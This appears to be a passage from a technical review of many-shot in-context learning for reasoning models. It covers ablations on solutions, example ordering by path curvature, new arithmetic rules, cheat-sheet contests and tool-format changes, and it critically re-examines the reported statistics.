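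If accuracy falls with the first few examples and then recovers, that would also reconcile these results with the harm that Wang and colleagues found from one to three examples. But the two experiments differ in other ways. Wang's team retrieved long solutions for each target and compared the results with a zero-shot score. In Chung's main experiment, all targets in a subject shared the same set of problems from that subject, with short solutions. Running Qwen3-14B with 0, 1, 3, 16 and 128 of Chung's examples would show whether accuracy drops before it rises.

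### Solutions replaced, problems kept

Chung and colleagues think the reasoning models learn procedures from the solutions. To test this, they kept every example problem and its final answer but replaced all the solutions with the solution to the first problem. A question about a circle might then come with a solution about a triangle, followed by the correct answer for the circle. These are the geometry scores in percent:

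| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 57.62 | 67.01 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | Replaced | 57.62 | 65.76 | 39 |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 66.17 | 73.07 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | Replaced | 67.01 | 70.56 | 17 |

With 128 examples, replacing the solutions lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 2.5 points, or 12 problems. If the results with the two prompts have a correlation of 0.5 across problems, the standard error of the difference is about

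$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{479}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 points. The loss is only slightly larger than that, and Qwen3-8B's loss of six problems is smaller still. Both models did worse with the replaced solutions, as the theory predicts, but the differences are too small to confirm it.

With useless solutions, Qwen3-8B still solved 39 more problems when given 128 examples instead of 16, compared with 45 more when the solutions were correct. Qwen3-14B kept about half of its gain when the solutions were useless. Much of the benefit in this test therefore came from something other than the solutions, perhaps the extra problems or their final answers. This fits the success of Agarwal's problem-only prompts and resembles the early finding that invalid reasoning in examples did little damage.

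Prompt length is another possible cause, but probably isn't enough by itself. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that Agarwal's team found that repeating the same examples didn't necessarily help and that the prompt needed different ones. Testing a prompt with 128 new problems and no answers would help separate these explanations in Chung's setting.

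Chung and colleagues also report that Qwen3-14B wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens on geometry with 128 examples than with 16. They suggest that the model had absorbed the procedures and needed less reasoning. However, irrelevant text can shorten reasoning too. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays before MATH500 problems, and the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. On harder Olympiad problems, adding Shakespeare passages lowered the model's accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%.

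In Rodionov and colleagues' experiments, most of the reasoning the model left out would have come after its first answer, when it normally checks its work. Qwen3-14B's shorter reasoning could therefore reflect less checking rather than better understanding. Its accuracy also rose, which unrelated text such as Shakespeare wouldn't explain, but the drop in tokens adds little to the case that the model learned procedures from the examples.

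### When similar problems need different methods

Chung and colleagues tested whether the models were simply finding and reusing the closest example. For each target problem, they made one set of examples from the most similar training problems and another from the least similar. Similar examples worked better on BANKING77, a task of sorting bank customers' questions by topic. On geometry and number theory, averaged over five models, similar examples consistently did worse than either the dissimilar examples or the fixed set.

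The paper illustrates the problem with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees and divides it into two parts, and the task is to find the length of the longer part. The longest side is 100 by Pythagoras's theorem. The area is $\frac{1}{2}\times 60\times 80=2400$, so the dividing line has length $2\times 2400/100=48$, and the longer part is $\sqrt{80^2-48^2}=64$.

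The retrieved example also contains right triangles that share sides, but each has a 60-degree angle. This makes one side half as long as another, so the solution halves 24 to get 12 and then 12 to get 6. That shortcut doesn't work for the target problem. Similarly worded problems can therefore need different methods, but the paper doesn't show an answer in which a model misapplied the shortcut.

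The comparison is also flawed because the similar examples ran from most to least similar, while the dissimilar ones ran in the opposite direction. If order matters as much as Chung and colleagues believe, it could account for part of the difference. Ordering both sets randomly would remove the problem.

With fewer examples, Vu and colleagues had found that similarity retrieval worked slightly better than random choice on MATH. It's unclear why the results differ, because both the models and the number of examples changed.

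### Solutions in the model's own words

Like Agarwal's team, Chung and colleagues replaced the textbook solutions with ones that the model had written. For the Qwen3 models, they took the first attempt at each problem, right or wrong. The older models made more mistakes, so the researchers could build sets in which every solution had a wrong final answer. These are the gains over textbook solutions in percentage points, averaged over five orders:

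| Model and subject | Solutions used | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 (geometry: 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | First attempts | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | First attempts | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Wrong answers only | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | Wrong answers only | 12.0 | 13.7 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

Wrong solutions from the model itself worked better as examples than correct ones from a textbook in all eight comparisons. This doesn't mean that bad mathematics helps, because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound steps. Chung and colleagues' explanation is that solutions are easier for a model to interpret when they follow its own way of reasoning.

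Their other results fit this explanation less well. Qwen3-8B did better on number theory with 16 or 32 solutions from Qwen3-14B than with its own, although they say a model's own solutions consistently beat those from a stronger model. With 128 solutions, it scored 81.2% using Qwen3-14B's and 88.5% using its own. Qwen3-14B also gained more than Qwen3-8B from writing its own examples at every size in the table above, although they say stronger models benefit less from doing so.

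A simpler explanation is that textbook solutions make a model depart from its usual style of solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 36% with either 16 or 90 of its own wrong solutions. With textbook solutions, its score rose from 23.6% to 32.8% as the number of examples grew. If its zero-shot score is also near 36%, its own solutions neither helped nor hurt, and adding more textbook examples only partly reversed a drop that textbook examples had caused. A zero-shot test would settle this too.

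Correct answers do matter in some tasks. Wan and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro solve 75 problems for each of 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The model averaged 74.1% when they put all of its solutions in the prompt and 79.6% when they kept only those with correct answers. Its score barely changed on multi-step arithmetic, from 96.8% to 96.5%, but rose from 84.8% to 95.5% on counting objects. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy on a coin-flip task fell sharply as more examples had false answers, but stayed fairly stable when only the reasoning was false.

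Wan and colleagues then searched for the best subset of the correct solutions and used it as examples while the model rewrote the whole pool. After two rounds, the average reached 87.1%. Each round required 32 trials on validation problems. Rewriting the solutions without selecting the best subset brought no significant gain on MATH or on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

### Does order matter more in longer prompts?

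In classification, the order of examples matters less as their number grows. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, shuffled the examples and counted how many of the model's answers changed. The share that changed with 1,000 examples was less than half the share with ten. Extreme orderings could still lower accuracy, and grouping 1,169 examples by label reduced it by 25.7 points on one dataset.

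*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found a similar result on four multiple-choice reasoning tasks. Accuracy averaged 65.0% with the examples in random order, and 64.1% and 64.8% with them sorted by similarity to the target, once in each direction. None of these differences is meaningful. Choosing examples by similarity, variety or difficulty also rarely beat choosing them at random.

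Chung and colleagues report the opposite pattern for worked mathematics examples. They tried five random orders of the same examples and found that scores varied more between orders as the number of examples grew. The table of repeated runs only partly supports this. The standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B, but for Qwen3-14B it was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128. A standard deviation estimated from only five orders is imprecise, so even a doubling could be chance.

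Part of the variation has nothing to do with order. The team used each developer's recommended settings, which for Qwen3 means sampling, so the same prompt can give different answers. MATH has 540 number theory problems in its test set. At 90% accuracy, the total variance per problem is $0.9\times 0.1=0.09$. If half of this comes from the model's own randomness, repeated runs of one prompt would have a standard deviation of

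$$\sqrt{0.045/540}\approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 points. This is as large as anything in Qwen3-14B's row of the table. Running a single order five times would show how much variation to expect without reordering.

Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, seems to be very sensitive to order, but mainly when the examples already suit it badly. Its geometry scores varied by 6 to 8 points in most of the tests with textbook solutions, far more than sampling could produce. When the examples used its own solutions, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

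### Ordering examples along a smooth path

Chung and colleagues suggest that a good prompt should move gradually from one idea to the next, as a textbook does. They measure this with embeddings. Each example, including its solution, becomes a point $e_i$ in a space with many dimensions, and the order of the examples defines a path through the points. At each point, they calculate the angle between the step that arrives and the step that leaves:

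$$\theta_i=\arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}.$$

An angle of 0° means that the path continues straight ahead, and 180° means that it turns back on itself. The calculation works the same way in a plane. Take the points $A=(0,0)$, $B=(2,0)$ and $C=(3,1)$. In the order A, B, C, the steps are $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so

$$\cos\theta=\frac{2\times 1+0\times 1}{2\times\sqrt2}\approx 0.707,\qquad \theta=45^\circ.$$

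In the order A, C, B, the steps are $(3,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The cosine of the angle between them is $-4/(\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{2})\approx -0.894$, so the angle is about 153°. The path is therefore much smoother in the first order. The total curvature of a longer path is the sum of its angles.

With 128 examples, there are far too many orders to check. The team's method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection (CDS), treats the task like planning a short route through a list of cities. It scores each pair of examples by combining the distance between them with an estimate of how sharply the path turns. CDS builds a route by repeatedly moving to the next example with the lowest score, improves it by swapping connections, and cuts the loop at its longest step. It repeats this from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest path. The whole process takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

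The program estimates the turn rather indirectly. For a step from A to B, it finds the example closest to their midpoint and calculates the angle of a path from A to B to that example. If an example lies exactly halfway, the path would have to turn back by 180°, so the step gets the highest possible penalty. This sensibly discourages the path from jumping over an example in between, but it doesn't measure the turn that the finished path will make at B. The program uses the real angles only for the final choice among the ten paths.

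These geometry scores are percentages. The researchers repeated the test with a second embedding model, BGE-M3. They used this model to build a control path that also kept similar examples close together but favoured sharp turns.

| Model | Order | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Original | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | CDS | 81.21 | 78.08 | 80.79 | 75.99 |
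| GPT-5.2 | CDS with BGE-M3 | 80.37 | 78.29 | 76.83 | 75.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sharp turns | 72.65 | 73.90 | 76.33 | 74.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | CDS | 65.55 | 68.27 | 68.89 | 73.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | CDS with BGE-M3 | 66.60 | 67.85 | 70.36 | 74.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | Sharp turns | 66.38 | 66.81 | 66.60 | 71.80 |

The paper's headline gain is GPT-5.2's rise from 75.37% to 80.79% with 64 examples. That is 26 more problems, or almost three standard errors under the same assumption about correlation as before. With BGE-M3, however, the gain shrinks to seven problems. On number theory, CDS left Qwen3-14B's average over the four sizes almost unchanged. The introduction gives an average gain of 3.81%, but the printed results for the two models and all three tasks average only about 1.6 points. (The third task asks questions about detective novels.)

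The control provides better evidence that order has some effect. Across geometry and number theory, both models and all four sizes, the smooth order beat the sharp-turn order in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. The comparisons share test problems and examples, so they aren't independent, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the difference may come from sharp turns lowering accuracy. With 16 number theory examples, Qwen3-14B scored 86.67% in the original order, 85.37% in the smooth order and 79.26% in the sharp-turn order.

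GPT-5.2's results also conflict with the claim that order matters more in longer prompts. Reordering 16 geometry examples raised its score by 5.2 points, while reordering 128 raised it by 0.2. Chung and colleagues argue that a long random order is more likely to contain abrupt jumps, which would make scores less stable. More examples do mean more jumps, but the average angle should vary less from one random order to another as the number of angles grows.

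They also report a correlation of −0.547 between curvature and accuracy across random orders of 128 examples. If the figure for a single subject comes from five orders, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.88 to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing CDS with the average of many random orders instead of one original order would give a more reliable estimate of its benefit.

### Paying for a long prompt

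A BANKING77 example averages about 27 tokens, and Chung and colleagues say that a geometry example is about 30 times as long. A geometry example would therefore be roughly 820 tokens, and 128 of them would be about 105,000. If the prompt for each of 479 test problems included all 128, the model would have to process about 50 million tokens of examples.

Software can reuse its computation on a fixed set of examples, but each new token still has to attend to the whole prompt. Honda and colleagues measured the time and input cost with GPT-4.1 on a simple logic task. With eight examples, the test took 158 seconds and the input cost $0.064. With 150 examples, it took 288 seconds and the input cost $1.196, even with stored prompts billed at a discount.

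Similarity retrieval selects different examples for each problem, so the software can reuse little of its earlier work. Golchin and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the prompt starts with a large fixed set and ends with the 20 examples most similar to the target. With 200 examples in total, the software can reuse its work on 180 and process only 20 new ones for each problem, which cuts computation to about a tenth of what full retrieval requires. With 50 examples, it cuts computation roughly in half.

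The fixed examples can be chosen at random. Alternatively, a program can group the test problems by their embeddings and pick examples close to the centre of each group, but this requires having many of the test problems in advance. Golchin and colleagues tested both versions with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four datasets, including GSM Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Their methods matched or beat the best alternative and used much less computation than full retrieval. They didn't test different orders because earlier research had found that order has little effect in long prompts, but that research was mainly about classification.

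Honda and colleagues shorten the prompt instead. They show the model all the examples once and ask it to write a cheat sheet of the points that are difficult for it. Later prompts contain only the cheat sheet and two examples to show the format. On eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks chosen because long prompts helped, GPT-4.1 averaged 87.1% with eight examples, 91.0% with 100 or 150, and 90.0% with the cheat sheet. The cheat sheet needed about 2,000 tokens instead of 42,000. On the 100 MATH problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88.0% with a cheat sheet, less than two percentage points above its score with eight examples.

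A fine-tuned model doesn't need to process examples with every request. In Bertsch and colleagues' classification tests, long prompts usually did better than fine-tuning when examples were scarce, but fine-tuning could overtake them with more data. They suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when limiting the computation per request matters most.

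## Rules the model has not met before

Most of the experiments so far used school and competition mathematics, which language models see in bulk during training. Strong models often gain nothing from worked examples on such problems, but they might still learn from examples that contain something new. Zhou and colleagues' test on base-9 addition suggests this, since correct examples helped GPT-3.5 a great deal. Later researchers changed the rules of arithmetic or chose a branch of algebra in which smaller models do little better than chance.

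### Addition before multiplication

In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of operations so that addition comes before multiplication. Under their rule, 3 + 2 × 4 is 5 × 4 = 20 instead of 11. Most of the test expressions have nested brackets. One of their sample problems is (3 × 5 + 4) + (2 + 9 × 0), which is 27 + 0 = 27 under the new rule and 21 under the usual one.

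The team builds its set of examples from the model's own mistakes. The set starts empty, and the model works through a list of practice expressions one at a time, each given along with every example collected so far. A program adds an expression to the set, with a correct step-by-step solution, only if the model answers it wrongly. The finished set goes into the prompt for every test expression.

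Suppose the list starts with 0 + 3 × 4 and 2 + 3 × 4, and the model falls back on the usual order. Its answer to the first is 12, which is correct under both rules, so the program adds nothing. Its answer to the second is 14 instead of 20, so the program adds that expression with the steps 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 × 4 = 20. For any expression of the form $a + b \times c$, the two rules differ by

$$(a+b)c-(a+bc)=a(c-1),$$

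which is zero when $a=0$ or $c=1$. If $a$ and $c$ are random digits from 0 to 9, that happens 19% of the time. Collecting failures tends to filter out these uninformative cases.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a controlled test of the same idea. The answer that fits the task appears with probability 0.95, and each of 16 other answers with probability 0.05/16. Seeing 2 + 3 × 4 = 20 would therefore multiply the odds of the new rule over the usual one by $0.95/(0.05/16)=304$. Seeing 0 + 3 × 4 = 12 would leave the odds unchanged, however many times the prompt repeated it, because both rules give 12. In the experiments, examples that identify the task did better because of this information, not because of their number.

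Fioravanti's test is less pure than this for two reasons. The examples include the steps, so even 0 + 3 × 4 would show the new order if its solution began with 0 + 3 = 3. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, also includes the rule that addition has priority, so the model only has to apply the rule, not infer it from the examples.

### Simple examples for harder expressions

Fioravanti and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and a reasoning version of each, on five sets of 200 random expressions. They compared ten random examples with ten that the model had failed on. The failures came either from expressions like those in the test or from simpler ones with a single level of brackets. These are the scores in percent on three of the sets:

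| Model | Levels of brackets | Zero-shot | Random examples | Failed examples | Failed simple examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 63.5 | 90.5 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1 | 94.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 87.0 |
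| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 | 44.5 | 45.0 | 46.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek chat | 2 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 41.3 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek chat | 3 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 1 | 95.5 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 2 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 79.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 3 | 31.5 | 35.5 | 32.0 | 47.0 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 27 points on the easiest expressions from random examples alone. That is far more than instruction-tuned models usually gain on GSM8K or MATH, and it fits the idea that examples help most when the task is unfamiliar. But it gained nothing on expressions with three levels of brackets.

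Choosing failures from the same kind of expression as the test helped little more than choosing them at random. For the three models that the team ran three times, the average advantage across all five sets was 1.4 points, mostly from the easiest set. The DeepSeek reasoner gained 6.3 points on average, but the team ran it only once per condition. On the easiest set, both conditions use failures from the same kind of expression, so the difference between its scores of 94.0% and 96.0% gives an idea of the noise.

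The simplicity of the examples mattered more. On the four harder sets, simple failures beat complex ones in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 5.4 points on average. Fu and colleagues found in 2022 that examples with more steps worked better, but their problems used ordinary arithmetic. With a new rule, a short solution may show more clearly where the rule applies. The experiment didn't test a prompt with ten random simple examples, so it's unclear whether the examples had to be ones the model had failed.

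The result also depends on the examples' format. The Gemini scores in the table come from prompts that put each step on its own line. When the researchers wrote the steps as a list in square brackets, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with simple examples than with complex ones, and examples made little difference to the reasoning version or lowered its score. Accuracy levelled off at about ten examples in all their tests.

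Fioravanti and colleagues don't report how the models score on the same expressions under the usual rule. A model that makes arithmetic slips in long expressions would fail many of them under either rule, so the new rule may not be the cause of part of the low scores. The method also needs a program that can already solve the task, so it is more useful for studying how models learn than for getting answers.

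### How many examples a description is worth

The words "+ has priority over *" describe the new rule completely, so a perfect reader would need no examples. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), Nguyen, Jiang and Kong propose a way to measure how much a description is worth, which could apply equally to a rule of arithmetic or to the documentation of a tool. They call it the predictive effective sample size (ESS). Let $R^{\text{desc}}(n)$ be a model's average error with the description and $n$ examples, and let $R^{\text{base}}(t)$ be its error with $t$ examples and no description. Then

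$$\mathrm{ESS}_n=n^*-n,$$

where $n^*$ is the smallest $t$ for which $R^{\text{base}}(t)=R^{\text{desc}}(n)$. If a description plus two examples gives the same error as twelve examples alone, the description is worth ten examples.

They first work out how many examples a description is ideally worth in linear regression, where the task is to find $d$ unknown coefficients from noisy data. A description estimates each coefficient with variance $1/c$, so a larger $c$ means a more specific description. Its error before any examples is $d/c$. When almost nothing else is known about the coefficients, $t$ examples alone leave an error of $d/(t-d-1)$. Setting the two errors equal gives $t=c+d+1$. With five coefficients and $c=100$, the description is worth about 106 examples.

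This changes completely if there is even a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task. Without examples, the reader can't tell whether it applies, and in the same setting it is worth at most about 4.7 examples, however specific it is. Examples let the reader check the description, so after 100 of them it is worth another 83.5 examples.

Nguyen and colleagues tested language models on a simpler problem. The prompt lists a few numbers that scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60, and the model predicts the next one. A description might add that the mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. This is as informative as $60^2/30^2=4$ numbers, so $c=4$. The best prediction is a weighted average of the description's mean $m$ and the average $\bar y$ of the $n$ numbers:

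$$\frac{cm+n\bar y}{c+n}.$$

If the prompt lists 560 and 600, this gives $(4\times 510+2\times 580)/6\approx 533$. If the description's standard deviation is 10 instead, $c=36$ and the prediction is about 514, much closer to the description's 510.

The team compared six models with this ideal predictor on 200 tasks. These are the values of the more specific description, measured in examples:

| Description | Ideal predictor | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
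|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 10, correctly stated | 34.6 | about the same for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B | less than a third of the ideal |
| Same description, but stated as 30 | 13.7 | 11 to 14 for the same three models | – |
| Correctly stated, with a 10% chance of being wrong | 5.0 | about 5 for GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6, two thirds of that for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1 for GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 |

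The second row is a control, because the description's mean is just as accurate as before and a model that only trusted it would do equally well. The drop shows that the reasoning models use the stated precision. In the third row, an ideal predictor that never revised its trust in the description would get a value of only 0.3. The reasoning models come to rely less on a description when the numbers conflict with it.

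Reasoning wasn't enough for every model. Qwen3.5-9B also predicted almost as well as the ideal, but its ESS with the most specific description is undefined because no number of examples alone brought its error as low as that description did. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors in about 2% of its replies with a description, and its ESS with the less specific description was lower with reasoning than without.

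These "examples" are single numbers with no solutions, and the right answer is a weighted average. Reasoning may help mainly because it lets the model work through that arithmetic. The same could be true of Fioravanti's expressions, where the reasoning version of Gemini scored 74.3% on two levels of brackets from the stated rule alone, more than twice the ordinary version's score. In both cases, the prompt contained the information, but the models without reasoning used it poorly.

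### How examples combine inside a model

A model that weighed evidence perfectly would give more weight to 2 + 3 × 4 = 20 than to 0 + 3 × 4 = 12. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this weighting inside language models, using short tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. In the past-tense task, "cut → cut" would be ambiguous because copying the word gives the same result, while "walk → walked" would show what the task is.

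Certain attention heads carry information about the task to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The sum of their outputs there is called the function vector. When researchers add this vector to the model's internal values on a prompt with no examples, the model can often do the task anyway. Wang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to all but one example at a time to get a vector $v_i$ for each. They found that the vector for the whole prompt is close to a weighted sum:

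$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i.$$

Unambiguous examples get more attention, so they contribute more to the sum. In one test on past tenses, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. When the researchers stopped the examples from exchanging information, those three received 32% of the attention given to examples, close to the 30% that equal shares would give them. In the intact model they received 61%, so each unambiguous example got about 3.6 times as much attention as each ambiguous one. In most of the ambiguous tasks, the other examples determined which ones the model attended to, while the final question affected how much attention examples got overall.

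The team tested the cause by replacing the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from clear examples in other prompts. Keys are the values that determine how much attention each part of a prompt attracts. After the replacement, the preference for the clear examples disappeared. Changing where the model attends also improved the function vector more consistently than changing the content it collects from each example.

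This may explain why accuracy in Fioravanti's tests levelled off at about ten examples. Once a few clear examples have set the direction, more examples like them add little. The comparison is only an analogy, because Wang and colleagues studied one-word answers with no reasoning steps, and most of their main results come from a model with about 2 billion weights. Correct examples don't always help. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that rewording the examples in a sentiment task, while keeping them correct, lowered accuracy, in some cases to below the zero-shot score.

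### A cheat sheet for 22 million problems

In March 2026, the mathematicians Terence Tao and Damek Davis launched a contest to find out how much new mathematics fits into a short prompt. *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), on Tao's blog What's new, sets out the rules and credits the idea partly to Honda and colleagues' work on cheat sheets. The problems come from the Equational Theories Project, which settled over 22 million questions about whether one equation implies another. Entrants wrote a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes. Without a cheat sheet, cheap models answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and early cheat sheets raised that to 55–60%.

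The equations concern an operation $\ast$ about which nothing else is assumed. SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* page gives a simple true case, in which $x=x\ast y$ implies $x=x\ast x$. If the first equation holds for every $y$, it holds when $y$ is $x$. The reverse implication fails for the operation $a\ast b=b$, which always returns the second item. Then $x\ast x=x$, but $x\ast y=y$, so $x=x\ast y$ is false whenever $x$ and $y$ differ. One such counterexample is enough to disprove an implication, while proving one requires an argument that covers every possible operation.

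Entrants could practise on 1,200 public problems at launch, and the organisers scored the entries on private ones. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B) had to use the same text without tools. The final leaderboard lists 1,061 participants.

*Birkhoff in 8.7 KB* describes an entry by Debtirtha Saha, who came 85th with an average accuracy of 57.7%. The cheat sheet lists nine operations, each with a quick test for whether an equation holds under it. For $a\ast b=b$, the test is whether the last variable on each side is the same. The model must answer "false" if the first equation passes one of these tests and the second fails it, and "true" otherwise. Worked examples go step by step through the tests that models often got wrong. Saha didn't test the cheat sheet without these examples, so their contribution is unknown.

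| Model | Normal | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.8 | 74.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0 | 56.5 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0 | 51.0 | 65.8 |

Saha suggests that Gemma, the smallest model, won on the extra-hard problems because it followed the procedure more faithfully. The other scores point the other way. The contest also reports F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "true" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true implications it finds). For gpt-oss-120b on the extra-hard problems, F1 was 66.4%. If 49.7% of those implications were true, a model that always answered "true" would get the same accuracy and

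$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.497\times 1}{0.497+1}\approx 0.664.$$

So gpt-oss-120b probably answered "true" almost every time, as the procedure requires when none of the nine operations gives a counterexample. On the same assumption, Gemma's scores imply that it answered "false" to about five problems in six, including about two thirds of the true implications, which the procedure never rejects when followed correctly.

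### A ceiling for single prompts

Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, tried more than 40 prompts for the contest over five weeks. The best results came on a public set of 400 hard problems, which Cázares used to compare prompts. The organisers' own benchmark gave very different scores for the same model, gpt-oss-120b:

| Prompt | Cázares's test | Organisers' benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat sheet | 59.75 | 56.3 |
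| Counterexamples first | 71.8 | 65.3 |
| One-element check first | 79.25 | 55.5 |

The last prompt gained almost 20 points in one test and nothing in the other, a benchmark on which it scored 55.5%. Cázares reports that score as 4.3 points below the benchmark's baseline, but compares it with the 59.75% from the first column. Against the benchmark's own baseline of 56.3%, the last prompt lost 0.8 points and the middle prompt gained 9.0, not the reported 5.6. Cázares also gives the benchmark's size as 20 problems, although a single run on 20 problems can't produce a score of 55.5%.

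The one-element check looks for equations that can hold only if the set has a single element. In $x=y\ast z$, for example, the right side does not depend on $x$. Such an equation implies every other, so the model can answer "true". But the paper describes the check as looking for a variable that appears exactly once on one side, which is too broad. In $x=x\ast y$, the variable $y$ appears once, yet the operation $a\ast b=a$ satisfies the equation on a set of any size. Cázares thinks the check made the model answer "true" too early on the official problems.

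Longer prompts often did worse. The longest, at 4,878 bytes, scored 54% on 50 problems, and one of 4,306 bytes led Llama to answer "false" every time. When Cázares merged a prompt that was good at finding true implications with one that was good at finding false ones, the merged prompt performed close to the average of the two. From this, Cázares argues that a single prompt reaches a ceiling of roughly 71–79% for gpt-oss-120b on the hard problems. This range summarizes one person's search, and the paper doesn't present it as a theoretical limit.

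Other entries give better evidence that high scores often don't carry over to other problems. Cázares lists 13 with official results on two public sets of hard problems. One scored 99.0% on the first set and 56.3% on the second, the same score as with no cheat sheet. Another, which its author named "hard3_overfitted", scored 51.0% on the first and 81.3% on the second. Only one entry exceeded 65% on both, with 83.0% and 70.8%. The list covers voluntary submissions from before the final results, so it may leave out the best ones.

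The contest's second stage replaced yes-or-no answers with proofs or counterexamples that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, and entrants submitted solvers instead of cheat sheets. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a Python program that searches for both proofs and counterexamples. The program solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation and came sixth.

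## When a known tool changes: prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fioravanti's models and Tao's contestants had to apply rules that were new to them. A changed tool is difficult for a different reason, because the model has already learned rules that are now wrong. To use a tool such as a calculator, a model writes a call, which is a line of text containing the tool's name and its inputs, or parameters. Developers can change the format of the call at any time, but the model's weights will still make the old one more likely.

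### One calculator, two versions

Suppose a model has learned to use a calculator function called DIVIDE, which takes the number to be divided first. A problem asks how many boxes of 12 a baker needs for 84 rolls:

```
DIVIDE(84, 12)      returns  7
```

The developers then rename the function QUOTIENT, put the divisor first and return the result in a labelled field. Three calls to the new version give three different results:

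```
DIVIDE(84, 12)      returns  Error: unknown function DIVIDE
QUOTIENT(84, 12)    returns  {"value": 0.142857}
QUOTIENT(12, 84)    returns  {"value": 7}
```

The first call fails visibly. The second uses the new name but the old argument order, so the calculator divides 12 by 84 and returns a wrong answer without an error message. Only the third is correct, and the model still has to read the 7 from the field.

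One remedy is to put new instructions in every prompt:

```
QUOTIENT(divisor, dividend) divides the second number by the first
and returns {"value": result}. It replaces DIVIDE.

Problem: A baker packs 84 rolls in boxes of 12. How many boxes?
Call: QUOTIENT(12, 84)
```

The other is to fine-tune the model on solved problems that use QUOTIENT. The prompt then needs only the problem:

```
Problem: A baker packs 84 rolls in boxes of 12. How many boxes?
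Call: QUOTIENT(12, 84)
```

The tool call is the same either way. But prompting works only if the model follows the prompt over its earlier training, while fine-tuning requires new training data and may interfere with what the model has learned about other tools.

### Old instructions, new tools

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, tested a harder case, in which the tools change but the prompt still describes the old ones. Their benchmark, ToolQA-D, has 700 easy and 730 hard test questions that require tools such as database searches and a Python interpreter. They used GPT-4 to rewrite the tools' names, parameters and response formats, making two changed versions. LoadDB became InitializeDatabase in one version and Init_DB in the other. Some changes went beyond renaming. One filter used to take a single string and now needed a separate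 entry for each condition.

Every prompt contained the old tool descriptions and three worked examples with old calls. If a model made a correct call to an old tool, the server returned an error that named the replacement and gave an example of its use.

The team compared prompting alone with two fine-tuning methods. Static-SFT fine-tunes a model on successful attempts with the old tools. ToolEVO, the team's own method, has the model explore one of the changed versions and then fine-tunes it on its successes.

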